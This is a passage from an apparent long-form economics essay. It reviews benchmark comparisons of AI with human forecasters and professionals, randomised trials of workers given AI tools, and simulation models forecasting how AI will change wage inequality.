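Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questions how much the announcement means. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and gives forecasters the market price. By 11 August it had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough finished market questions, 442 had scored worse than the price they received, and none had reliably beaten it. An AI called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters came closest. A forecaster who repeated the price would therefore have done about as well as either. Two forecasters who stay near the price will get similar scores even if one understands the world much better. The objection does not apply to the Metaculus tournaments, where the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

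### Customer service, software, medicine and mathematics

Many published AI results don't show how AI compares with workers, because they include no workers' scores. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 completed 73.1% of a set of programming tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person about 20 hours each. It did not report how many of them a good or a poor programmer would complete. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, but its table included no doctors' scores. Scores like these are useful for comparing models, but a model with such a score could be better than every doctor or worse than most of them.

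A score close to the maximum is more informative because it leaves little room for anyone to do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% on a test of complicated customer-service work for a telephone company, which puts AI at or near the level of the best human agents on this part of a support job. However, another AI model simulated the customers, so the score does not show how the system would handle an angry caller whose problem does not fit the company's procedures.

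Mathematics has problems that no human has solved, which makes it simple to compare AI with the best people. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model had helped solve long-open mathematical problems and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that three months earlier the best model had solved six or seven of the ten problems in a different test of research mathematics. AI has therefore helped solve some problems that the best mathematicians had not, while failing on others of a similar kind in the same year.

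Besides proving theorems, mathematicians choose which problems to work on, explain results and supervise students. If those who are best at proofs are also best at choosing problems, Benzell and Myers's model implies that further progress in AI proofs will widen the gap in output between them and their colleagues. The best professional forecasters were still ahead of any single bot in summer 2026, so the model implies that a better bot would continue to narrow the gap in output among forecasters.

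## Experiments that give workers an AI tool

Benzell and Myers's model implies that an AI ranked in the middle of a workforce will help the weaker workers and have no effect on the strongest. In the first weeks of 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, researchers began giving an AI tool to some workers and not others to test who benefits.

In most of these trials, everyone first does a task without AI, which gives each person a starting score. Everyone then does a second task, but only a randomly chosen group gets the AI. Graders mark the work without knowing who had help. Because the two groups should otherwise be alike, the researchers can attribute any difference between their second scores to the AI. They then compare the gains of people with low and high starting scores.

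### Luck and the top of the scale

A starting score reflects both skill and luck. Someone who gets 3 out of 7 may write badly or may have drawn a harsh grader, and unlucky people tend to do better next time with or without AI, an effect called regression to the mean. If researchers compare scores before and after only for people who received the tool, part of the weaker half's gain would have happened without it.

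In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. For the second task, they offered half of them ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Among people without ChatGPT, the correlation between the two grades was 0.41, so those who scored one standard deviation below average on the first task were, on average, only about 0.41 standard deviations below on the second. Low scorers therefore closed more than half of the gap without any help, which a study with no control group could have mistaken for an effect of the AI. With ChatGPT the correlation was 0.14, so the AI removed about two thirds of the gap that would have remained without it.

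The grading scale can also make a gap appear to narrow. A person whose work earns 6.5 out of 7 can gain at most half a point, however much the work improves. In Noy and Zhang's trial, people with high first grades kept them and people with low first grades gained one or two points. But a simpler explanation for this is that most users handed in much the same thing. A third said they had submitted ChatGPT's first answer unchanged. Those who edited it spent 3.3 minutes on average, and this did not raise their grades. Users' grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output. This is close to Benzell and Myers's rule that people who hand over a task get the machine's quality in place of their own.

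Whether inequality fell depends partly on how you count the time saved. ChatGPT saved people at every level about ten minutes out of 27. Suppose a strong writer earns a 6 and a weak writer a 3, each in 27 minutes. With ChatGPT, both take 17 minutes, the strong writer still earns a 6, and the weak writer earns a 4. The gap in grades shrinks from three points to two. In grade points per hour, the difference grows slightly, from 6.7 to 7.1, while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. If the weak writer had gained two points instead of one, the hourly difference would have dropped to 3.5. Grade points are a crude measure of output, but an employer who pays by the hour cares about speed as well as quality, and a trial that compares only grades leaves out speed.

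### Trials in which the gap narrowed

In the best-known trial, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some got GPT-4, others got GPT-4 with a short lesson on using it, and the rest worked without AI. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes the results. On an assignment to develop and launch a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks than those without AI, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher.

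The 2023 working paper reported that quality improved by about 43% for the lower half of the consultants and 17% for the upper half. Lichtinger and others still quote those figures, but the version published in March 2026 reports 31% and 11%. In both versions, the lower half improved more than twice as much as the upper half.

These percentages compare the consultants' work with AI to their own earlier work without it, so luck probably inflates the lower half's gain and reduces the upper half's. Readers of One Useful Thing, the newsletter of Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, raised this problem, and one suggested splitting the consultants without AI in the same way to see how much their lower half "improved". Grades also varied more among consultants who had GPT-4 but no lesson (a standard deviation of 0.61 points) than among those without AI (0.45). The lower half very probably did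 gain more, but the group's grades did not become more alike.

The researchers also wrote an assignment that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to advise a company on its brands, and the right answer depended on combining a spreadsheet with hints in interview notes, which the AI missed. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also taken the lesson. Unfamiliarity with the tool cannot explain the drop, since the consultants who had been taught to use it did worst. Benzell and Myers concede in a footnote that results like this count against their assumption that people know when the machine is better.

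Cruces and colleagues avoided the problem of lucky and unlucky starting scores by comparing people with different amounts of education. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45 and asked them to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution in reply to an e-mail from an imaginary boss. Of the participants, 520 had not started a degree after secondary school or had completed less than half of one. Some participants had an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, a much later model than the one Noy and Zhang used.

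The AI assistant raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.242 standard deviations and those of better educated participants by 0.834. The gap between the groups fell from 0.548 to 0.139 standard deviations, a drop of three quarters. Scores with AI were still well spread out rather than bunched at the top of the scale. The choice of task matters, however. Haslberger and colleagues ran a related study in Britain. Without AI, people with more education did no better than others in that study, so there was no education gap for AI to narrow.

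Right after sending the e-mail, Cruces's participants answered questions about the same case without the assistant. The less educated people who had used it scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had learned something, but they still scored 0.200 standard deviations below the better educated people who had used it. Heavy users of the assistant wrote good e-mails whether or not they worked hard, but only those who worked hard did much better on the questions. Participants chose how hard to work, so this difference may reflect the kind of person who makes an effort rather than the effort itself. Even so, the two groups would be nearly interchangeable to an employer who needs only the e-mail, but not to one who wants to discuss it with its author the next day.

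Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments by Cui and others with similar results for early AI tools in software development. The 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks on average with an AI coding assistant, and the less experienced gained most.

A gap can also narrow because the strongest workers get worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, which gave randomly chosen agents an assistant built on its Qwen models. The assistant diagnosed each customer's problem and suggested a solution, which the agent could send, change or ignore. On average, agents with access worked faster and got better ratings, but customers came back with the same problem within three days about as often as before.

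The researchers then sorted the agents into five groups by their earlier ratings. Ratings rose most among the weaker agents. In the top fifth, ratings fell, and more customers came back with the same problem. Luck cannot explain the fall, because the researchers could compare these agents with equally well-rated ones who had no assistant. The five-star limit cannot explain it either, because a limit can only keep ratings from rising. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the best agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the tool interrupted a way of working that had served these agents well.

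Benzell and Myers's model does not include this harm. A researcher who commented on Lichtinger's essay reports a similar pattern in his own experiment, and suggests that knowledgeable people struggle to combine the AI's extra information with what they already know. In both cases the gap narrows partly because the more knowledgeable people do worse.

### Trials in which the gap widened

Benzell and Myers list ten studies that report how AI tools affect inequality. Seven found that inequality fell, in advertising copy, legal work, coding, consulting, professional writing, customer support and taxi driving. Three found that it rose, and all three randomly assigned access to AI.

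Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4. According to Cruces and colleagues, revenue and profit did not change much on average, because owners whose businesses had been doing well gained and those whose businesses had been doing badly lost. Dang and Nguyen (2026) report in *Verified, not generated* that both groups in this trial asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

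This evidence has some advantages over graded essays. Profit has no maximum, and fluent writing alone does not raise it. Luck evening out also could not have produced this result, because it would make struggling businesses seem to recover.

In Roldán-Monés's trial at a university debating competition, AI helped the stronger debaters more. Kim and colleagues found that AI also widened the performance gap in investment analysis. In the Kenyan study, the weaker business owners ended up worse off than if they had never had the tool, whereas the weaker debaters may just have gained less.

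Some trials find that AI changes how people rank against each other instead of widening the existing gaps. For *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Bharat Anand and Lihi Idan asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly in engineering, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except language models. The ChatGPT users did better on average in the exam that followed. Their skill at getting good answers from an AI and checking them predicted how much they gained, while their college grades and prior knowledge did not. Students who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse. Students rated the skill themselves in a survey before the trial, so the ratings may partly reflect confidence.

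### Why the results differ

Dang and Nguyen suggest that the direction of the effect depends on who has to separate good AI output from bad, which they call the judgement burden. A Kenyan shopkeeper has to decide which advice suits her shop, and an owner who already runs a business well is better able to choose. In contrast, a company can build its support agents' best answers into an AI tool, so that a newcomer has much less to judge.

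One study tested the idea in a first-year economics course at a British university. For half of the course, the teachers supplied podcasts and study guides that an AI had made and a named tutor had checked. Marks on that half were 2.34 out of 50 higher than expected from the other half and the previous year's students, and about three quarters of the gain came from the bottom fifth. But the teachers gave nobody unchecked material, and weaker students might have gained just as much from that or from extra notes written by a person. The study was also not randomised and covered only 170 students.

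A randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of how people use a tool. High-school students practised mathematics with GPT-4, either unrestricted or with safeguards that made it act as a tutor. Students with unrestricted access did better in practice but worse in the exam, which they took without the AI. The tutor version largely avoided this harm. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that the two versions had the same capability but different designs. Even a perfect measure of the AI's capability would therefore not have predicted the results.

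The judgement burden does not fit every case. Consultants at a leading firm are about as good as anyone at evaluating business advice, yet many of them accepted GPT-4's recommendation of the wrong brand. Skill at a job may be a poor predictor of how well someone spots a machine's mistakes in it, particularly when the machine has just been right about many similar things.

Benzell and Myers explain the mixed results by how workers' skills are correlated with one another and how the AI ranks among the workers. Two accounts could explain why the AI widened the gap between Roldán-Monés's student debaters. The strongest debaters may speak brilliantly but do mediocre research, in which case an AI that supplies arguments would help them first. Or the best debaters may be better at everything, and the AI may already find better arguments than any student, in which case further progress also widens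 the gap. A less capable AI would have widened the gap in the first case and narrowed it in the second. To tell which account is right, Roldán-Monés would have needed separate scores for research and delivery, and a measure of how the AI ranked at research.

Neither account can explain the losses in Kenya, because people in the model use the AI only when it helps them. Some owners must have trusted bad advice or misapplied good advice, and both are errors of judgement.

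Two of the experiments don't fit a more popular explanation, that AI helps weak workers with simple tasks and strong workers with complex ones. Benzell and Myers quote *The Economist*, which concluded this in June 2025 by comparing early and newer studies. The weaker consultants gained more from AI when launching a new product, which is hardly a simple task. For the e-mail in Argentina, people also had to find the cause of a problem in several sources and invent a remedy.

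How researchers measured success may matter more than complexity. In the trials by Noy and Zhang and by Cruces and colleagues, graders marked writing that AI could produce almost entirely by itself, so a weak participant could get most of the way to a good grade by submitting the AI's text. In Kenya researchers measured profit, which depends on what the owner does after reading the advice, such as whether she raises a price, moves her stall or stops selling on credit. The same explanation would fit the debating competition, where students had to speak for themselves. But three trials are too few to settle the matter, and the gap in ratings between Alibaba's agents narrowed even though they also did much of the job themselves after the AI made its suggestion.

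### Comparing AI models within one trial

To show what happens to the gap as AI improves, researchers have to give different people models of different quality. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did this with 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each had one of thirteen models or none. The models' training compute, the amount of calculation used to make them, varied by a factor of somewhat more than 100. The largest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024.

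Every tenfold increase in compute cut the time per text by 12.3% and raised the grade by a quarter of a point out of 7. Merali divided the translators by how quickly they had translated a first text without AI. A tenfold increase cut the time by 21.1% for the slower half and 4.9% for the faster half. Luck on the first text is much less of a problem here than in a before-and-after comparison, because a translator who happened to be slow on that text would have sped up afterwards whichever model she received, so her luck would not create a difference between models.

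However, the two percentages overstate the contrast. They correspond to savings of about 90 and 21 seconds, and Merali seems to have divided both by the same average time of about seven minutes. The slower half took longer to begin with, so if each saving were divided by that half's own time, the slower half's percentage would be less than four times the faster half's.

The faster half's saving of 21 seconds is also too small to distinguish from zero. Benzell and Myers's model predicts no saving for faster translators while an AI is worse than they are but better than slower translators. The gap in translation time therefore narrowed throughout the range that Merali tested, with no sign of a reversal. But Merali fitted a single straight line to each half of the translators, so the method could not have detected a gap that first narrows and then widens.

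*Prompt adaptation* means changing one's instructions to suit a better model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports an experiment that separated the effect of these changes from the effect of using a better model with the same instructions. The better model alone narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger users, while changing the instructions helped users at all levels about equally. Some of the narrowing may have occurred because the stronger users were already near the maximum score and had little room to improve.

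Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, repeated the design with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again using thirteen models. He also graded what the models produced on their own for analytical tasks such as interpreting test results and writing reports. People without AI averaged 3.52 out of 7.

| Models | Grade of the AI's work alone | Grade of people using the AI |
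|---|---|---|
| Weaker | about 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest | about 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 |

Merali's participants improved the work of weak models but made the work of strong ones worse. Under Benzell and Myers's rule, those with a strong model would have submitted its work unchanged. They had good reason to, because a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay from $15 to $30. Noy and Zhang's participants had mostly submitted ChatGPT's text with few changes, and their grades matched ChatGPT's.

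In Merali's experiment, the strongest models clearly outperformed the average participant, and probably most of the others. This is the range in which the predicted reversal should begin, with better AI widening the gap between workers. However, the average quality of the finished work did not change as the models improved. If users keep pulling the AI's work back towards their own standard, the gap in quality would stop narrowing without starting to widen. Merali's graph shows averages, so it does not rule out growing differences between strong and weak users.

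Speed did keep improving, and each year of model improvement cut the time per task by about 8%. The reduction was 10.7% on analytical tasks but only 4.8% on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart and e-mailing it, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Participants could only exchange text with the AI through a simple chat page. Merali warns that this probably understates what AI can do for multi-step tasks, since an agent would take over more of the work.

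Software developers were among the first to use agents, and the evidence about them hints that agents help experienced workers more. *The Capability Transfer* cites 2026 work by Sarkar on two kinds of coding tool. With tools that complete the line a programmer is typing, less experienced developers accepted more of the suggestions. With agents, experienced developers accepted more suggestions and got results closer to what they wanted. This makes sense if completing lines helps with typing and recall, which novices lack, while an agent writes the whole program and leaves its user to specify and check the work, both of which are easier with experience. In Benzell and Myers's terms, the machine has then taken over the task at which novices were catching up, and people differ only in the tasks that remain.

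However, accepting suggestions only measures use, and developers who accept more do not necessarily produce more. Other results point the other way. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reviews a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which AI slowed down experienced developers working on software they knew well. The review argues that these developers were the most likely to have perfected their own methods, much like Alibaba's best agents. The trial used tools from early 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so it is weak evidence about experienced developers now. The same review reports that AI systems for writing up medical consultations saved time mainly for doctors who had been slow at their paperwork.

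### What happens when the firm decides

Lichtinger, drawing on research with Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum, accepts that AI narrows gaps between workers in most trials but objects to treating this as a prediction about inequality. One reason he gives is that the trials give everyone the same task, whereas employers give juniors work that is usually easier for AI to do. Juniors could therefore gain most from AI on a trial's shared task while AI makes their ordinary work unnecessary.

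He thinks another omission may matter most for inequality. In a trial, researchers give the AI to a worker, but a firm can give the task to the AI and do without the worker. Trials don't measure the jobs lost this way or the vacancies that firms decide not to advertise. In Noy and Zhang's trial, ChatGPT cut writing time by 40%, so six people could do the work of ten if a firm needed no more writing than before. The gap in quality between the ten would be narrower, but four could lose their jobs, and the trial doesn't show which four.

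Noy and Zhang make much the same point about their own work. They expect demand for programming to grow a lot if it gets cheaper, but are less sure that demand for advertising would. They also ask whether it is better to have one senior manager direct the AI to make advertisements or ten juniors write its prompts and edit its drafts. Their trial cannot answer this, and the two arrangements would have opposite consequences for juniors.

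Defenders of the trials reply that a trial measures one thing well. Firms that adopt AI may differ in many ways from firms that do not, so anyone who compares their staff numbers has to guess how much of the difference is due to AI. Assigning access at random removes that doubt for the question the trial addresses. Benzell and Myers add that trials produce results quickly, which matters when the technology changes every few months.

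Defenders can also argue that firms will probably consider what people produce with AI when they decide whom to keep. If an assistant brings a novice close to an expert who earns twice as much, an employer has a reason to keep the novice. The trial in Argentina is stronger evidence against the objection, because it compares people who would normally hold different jobs. Its result suggests that less educated people could do some office work that employers now reserve for graduates. But participants took 21 minutes on average, and employers consider much more than the ability to write one good e-mail when they hire.

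The objection is strongest when people use trial results to predict effects on a whole economy. Merali's 2025 paper does this for productivity. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) by the expected gain on those tasks over the next decade (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%), and concludes that AI could raise American productivity by about 20%. His translation study had estimated 6.9%. Merali states that the calculation assumes jobs will keep the same tasks and leaves out changes in employment and wages, but those changes would determine who gets the gain.

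A trial could drop some of these assumptions by giving AI to randomly chosen teams and letting their managers reorganise the work. Alibaba's trial was large enough for this, but the company assigned customers to agents the same way throughout. A manager who knew that the assistant helped the weakest agents and disrupted the best could send routine refunds to newcomers with AI, or to a chatbot alone, and leave difficult customers to experienced agents without AI. The agents would then be doing different work, so the gap in their customer ratings might grow or shrink for reasons that have little to do with how good the AI is.

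## Simulations of AI's effect on wages

Economists use simulations to estimate how AI will affect wages because no trial can let a whole workforce change jobs. They calibrate a task-based model, choosing its parameters so that it reproduces the jobs and wages of a real economy before AI. They then change the technology in the model and calculate the new wages. The results hold only if the assumptions about what AI can do and how workers and firms will respond are correct. Published results differ even on whether inequality will rise or fall.

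### How skills become wages

Althoff and Reichardt (2026) made the most detailed forecast in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*. They start from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which describes 19,530 tasks. In their model, each task requires a level from 1 to 7 in each of five skills (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal). For reading, level 2 means following step-by-step instructions for a form, and level 6 means understanding a scientific article about surgery.

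Althoff and Reichardt estimate that a worker who is one level short of a task's requirement in one skill produces 4.3% less on that task, and a worker who is two levels short produces 16% less. Their estimates come from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979 and records their test scores, jobs and pay.

Each year, workers in the model choose among 93 groups of occupations. They consider the pay, what they would learn, and the cost of switching occupations, which is equivalent to losing 29% of their pay. Employers pay workers the value of what they produce, and the price of each occupation's output adjusts to supply and demand. If AI enabled many more people to work as engineers, for example, engineering would get cheaper and engineers would earn less.

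Wages are more equal in the model than in reality, partly because the model leaves out differences by region, race and sex. Its 90–10 ratio before AI is 2.96, compared with 4.01 in the survey.

AI can augment, automate or simplify a task. In this model, augmentation makes everyone who does the task more productive by the same percentage, and workers spend the time that automation frees on their other tasks.

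### Language models as raters

Althoff and Reichardt used language models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to estimate how far AI augments, automates or simplifies each of the 19,530 tasks. To measure simplification, they asked the models what level of each of O*NET's 35 detailed skills a task requires with and without AI, a total of 683,550 questions per model. They count a task as automatable if the model estimates that AI can complete at least 90% of it.

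The answers depend on how good AI becomes, so the questions covered three scenarios from a forecasting study by Karger and colleagues.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Tasks it can automate | Change in the 90–10 wage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 14% | −13% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days | 22% | −24% |
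| Rapid | Most mental and physical tasks, better than people | 37% | −33% |

In June 2026, Althoff and Reichardt considered the slow scenario closest to AI's abilities at the time. In the moderate scenario, which they use for their main results, AI saves 25% of working time on the average task, and the most common change in a skill requirement is a drop of one level.

As one check on the language models' ratings, two economists rated the skills needed for tasks in their own occupation, covering 200 combinations of task and skill. The two economists' ratings had a correlation of 0.66, and the models' ratings matched each economist's almost as closely, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.65. The three models' ratings were more closely correlated with one another, at 0.76 to 0.87. The models may therefore share mistakes, in which case using several models protects the forecast less than it seems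 to.

Another check compares the rated time savings with the results of 20 experiments. The average is roughly 29% for the ratings and 24% for the experiments. But the experiments range from a 19% slowdown to a 65% gain, while 17 of the 20 ratings are exactly 30%. The ratings therefore estimate the average effect of AI fairly well but are a poor guide to how the effect differs between kinds of work, and any forecast for a particular occupation depends on those differences.

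Economists also use judgement when they borrow numbers from other research. Althoff and Reichardt, for example, assume that automation cuts the cost of every automatable task in the economy by 27%, a figure that Acemoglu derived from experiments.

### Why simplification narrows the gap

In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage falls by 24%, from 2.96 to about 2.25. The dollar gap between these two wages also shrinks. Given the lower ratio, the gap could grow only if the 10th-percentile wage rose by more than 57%, and no wage group gains that much.

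Most of the rise in average wages comes from augmentation, which alone would raise them by 22%. Automation alone would raise them by 8%, and simplification alone would lower them by 3%. Simplification accounts for the whole fall in inequality. With only augmentation and automation, inequality would rise slightly.

Suppose that writing a report requires verbal skill 5. A worker at level 5 meets the requirement, while a worker at level 3 loses 16% of her output. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, she loses only 4.3%, so her output on the task rises by 14%. The stronger worker gains nothing because he already met the requirement. He is still somewhat more productive, since higher skill helps with every task in the model, but his lead is smaller.

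Simplification also narrows the pay gap between occupations. When more people can do a well-paid job, more of them choose it, its output gets cheaper and its pay falls relative to other jobs. In the moderate scenario, architecture and engineering is among the groups that gain the most workers and whose average pay falls most relative to other groups. Pay rises most in building cleaning and maintenance, where employment falls. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern among inventory clerks and accounting clerks.

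Simplifying tasks can reduce average wages because workers in the model learn from tasks that are somewhat too hard for them. Easier tasks teach them less, so average verbal skill drops from 3.58 to 3.34 in the long run.

Two occupations show how the three effects combine. The language models rated all 12 tasks of telemarketers as automatable, and simplification hardly affects them, so employment in their group collapses while relative pay stays about the same. Management analysts are in a group whose work AI both simplifies and automates. Simplification draws people in and lowers pay, while automation removes jobs. The group ends up with 3% fewer workers and flat wages, while wages elsewhere rise.

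Althoff and Reichardt justify simplification mainly by the experiments in which less skilled workers gained most from AI. But in their model, simplification can only narrow the gap between people doing the same task, because lowering a requirement always helps the people furthest below it most. The ratings determine how much the gap narrows. They could have shown that AI makes some tasks harder, which would widen the gap, but on average across the 35 skills, the main ratings do not show this for any task.

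### The cost of adopting AI

These results assume that everyone for whom AI is useful uses it. Surveys from 2024 show that less educated workers used generative AI less than better educated colleagues in the same occupation. Althoff and Reichardt therefore add an adoption cost, set so that the model reproduces this pattern. The cost is 28% of output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22% for the quarter who learn fastest. Employers adopt AI for the slowest learners only if it raises the value of their work by at least 39%, and for the fastest learners only if it raises it by at least 28%.

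With these costs, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%. The forecast of lower inequality is therefore much more robust than the forecast of higher pay. Some people must earn less than they did before AI, since the average hardly changes while lower-paid workers catch up. Halving or doubling the difference in costs between slow and fast learners gives similar results.

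Althoff and Reichardt estimated the costs of using AI when the technology was new and expect them to fall, so the estimates may be too high for a long-run forecast. The model also treats AI as too costly for every worker who does not use it, though some may have had an employer who banned it.

SIEPR's *Study*, a summary by the Stanford institute that supported the research, says that AI will ultimately raise wages for all workers. That does not match the results of the version with adoption costs. Althoff, quoted in the summary, more carefully says that the research highlights "the more optimistic case" for inequality.

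### How the forecast has changed

In their November 2025 draft, Althoff and Reichardt (2025) estimated an average wage gain from AI of 24%, with gains of over 40% in the bottom half of the distribution. The estimated average gain was 21% in a January abstract, quoted in *AI, labor markets, and wages* (2026) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. By June it was 28%, or 0.3% with adoption costs included.

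The more detailed results have changed more between versions. In the November version, each extra level of verbal skill reduced a worker's gain from AI by 3%, while extra mathematical skill slightly increased it. In the June version, each level of verbal skill reduced the gain by 0.8%, and mathematical skill reduced it too. The estimates of how skills affect output are the same in both versions, so the changes probably come from new ratings of AI. Every version predicts that wage inequality will fall.

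### A forecast of higher inequality

Acemoglu and Loebbing reach the opposite conclusion with their model of interior automation, in which machines first take over tasks in the middle of the skill range. They calibrate it to American wages in 1980 and to estimates of how automation changed wages between then and 2016. Over that period, the price of equipment and software fell by 79%, adjusted for inflation.

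To represent AI, Acemoglu and Loebbing make machines more productive at tasks that machines did not do before, both simpler and more complex than those already automated. Machines barely improve at the tasks they already do. The size of the improvement is also an assumption, chosen so that AI adds as much to the economy's output, after paying for the machines, as another 79% fall in the price of machines would.

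In Acemoglu and Loebbing's simulations, AI harms the lowest-paid workers more than cheaper machines do and benefits the highest-paid workers more. When machines get better at work they already do, production becomes cheaper and no worker loses a task, so workers of every kind benefit. AI brings little of this benefit and pushes automation further into low-paid work. Acemoglu and Loebbing plot the wage changes but don't give a figure for the 90–10 ratio, and they call their calibration preliminary.

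The two forecasts differ in how AI affects weaker workers. Both use an elasticity of about 0.5 for how easily one task substitutes for another, taken from the same study by the economist Anders Humlum. But suppose a care assistant can't write patient assessments well enough to become a care manager. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI can make the assessments easier to write, so she can compete for the better job. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, machines can't improve her writing. They can only take over tasks, including some of hers, and the people they displace compete with her for the remaining tasks.

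The forecasts also differ in which tasks AI affects. Althoff and Reichardt used language models to rate how much AI would simplify each task. Installing, maintaining and repairing equipment was rated as simplified least, and clerical occupations shrink most in their forecast. Acemoglu and Loebbing allow AI to spread to all kinds of low-paid work, which would fit capable robots better than chatbots. In their November draft, Althoff and Reichardt also simulated AI robots and concluded that the effects depend on the kind of AI.

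When Althoff and Reichardt switch simplification off, their model predicts a slight rise in inequality instead of a fall. Simplification is therefore the main reason the two papers disagree about whether inequality will rise or fall. Althoff and Reichardt have much better evidence on which tasks AI affects, since Acemoglu and Loebbing only change the shape of one curve. But Acemoglu and Loebbing's model may fit better where AI agents do whole tasks by themselves and a firm has no reason to give the tool to a weaker worker.

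### Workers with different strengths in the same occupation

Wage inequality can also narrow for reasons other than simplification. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) studies jobs in which a machine takes over some of the tasks. Workers then spend more time on the remaining tasks, and their pay depends on how good they are at them.

Suppose support agents spend 40% of their time diagnosing faults and 60% explaining fixes. One agent has skill 4 at diagnosing and 2 at explaining, and her colleague has skill 2 at diagnosing and 4 at explaining. If a machine takes over all the diagnosing, both spend the whole day explaining. In Freund and Mann's wage equation, the better diagnoser's pay then falls by 24% and the better explainer's rises by 32%, even though both were equally exposed to AI. These figures exclude any change that affects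 all support agents alike.

Simulating AI's effect on wages across the whole economy requires knowing how good people are at each task, which no survey records. The simulation estimates this from pay and job choices. If someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, her pay as an engineer indicates how well she codes. Economists both code and write, so her pay as an economist then indicates how well she writes. The simulation groups O*NET's tasks into 38 kinds and uses a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind. For automation, it uses existing ratings of which tasks language models can do entirely.

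Their 2025 version holds the price of each occupation's output fixed. Office workers who chose their jobs because they were good at processing information lose the most, and many of them move to other occupations and earn less. Office workers gain if they are better at dealing with customers or coordinating. People who move into office jobs from other occupations gain the most, because AI now does the part of the work they were bad at.

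The version that Freund and Mann (2026) presented in June lets prices adjust. Moderate exposure raises pay on average because workers can concentrate on the tasks they do best, but high exposure lowers it because machines take over those tasks. Some workers whose pay falls stay in their occupation because the other jobs they might take depend on the same skills and have lost value too.

Low earners gain slightly more than high earners. Average changes at each wage level range from about −1% to +3%, although individual workers can gain or lose far more. The wage gap narrows because AI reduces the value of analytical skill, which is more common among high earners. The model could have produced the opposite result if AI had automated other tasks.

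Freund and Mann estimate a correlation of only 0.10 between analytical and social skill across the workforce, which is at the bottom of the range in earlier studies. Benzell and Myers's condition that skills correlate positively may therefore often not hold in jobs that need both.

### Easier entry against higher productivity

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, focus on people who could not do a job before AI. They describe two opposing effects on pay. AI raises pay by making each worker in an occupation more productive, but lowers it by reducing the expertise needed to enter, which brings in competitors.

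Suppose customers spend $1,000 an hour on translation, and 20 translators share it, earning $50 each. AI makes translation cheaper and better, and customers now spend $1,300. If nobody new can do the work, each translator earns $65. If AI also enables ten more people to translate, each of the 30 earns about $43. The original translators then earn less than before, even though customers spend more on translation, while a newcomer who used to earn $30 earns more.

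Whether wages become more equal across occupations depends on which occupations become easier to enter. Easier entry into law would reduce inequality, while easier entry into a job that already pays poorly could increase it. Like Althoff and Reichardt, Hosseini and Lichtinger rely on language models' ratings of O*NET tasks, so their results have the same weakness. Their model is simpler, with one kind of skill and no learning over a career.

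Workers' ability to change occupations can also limit wage inequality. Carpena and Galle's model, summarised in RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, takes the productivity gains of management consultants in an experiment and scales them to other occupations by their exposure to AI. In the model, real income rises by 8.7% on average and by about 9.3% for people who did not finish high school. The share of workers employed as scientific technicians falls by about 2.5%, while the share in mechanical and transport work rises by almost 1.5%. These moves spread the effect of AI across occupations and keep wage gaps small. If people could not change jobs so easily, the exposed occupations would bear more of the loss and wages would become less equal.

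### Wages and wealth

These forecasts all cover only or mainly income from work. Althoff and Reichardt say they leave out, among other things, the income of business owners and investors. That income could be large. In their model, workers receive all of an occupation's revenue before AI, but if AI can automate 22% of the tasks, about 20% of the revenue goes to the AI's owners.

The IMF working paper by Rockall and colleagues includes capital in its simulation, so it could forecast that wages in Britain would become more equal while wealth became much less equal. When firms in the simulation can choose how much AI to adopt, they automate well-paid tasks most because automating them saves the most money. This raises the return on capital, which makes wealth more unequal.

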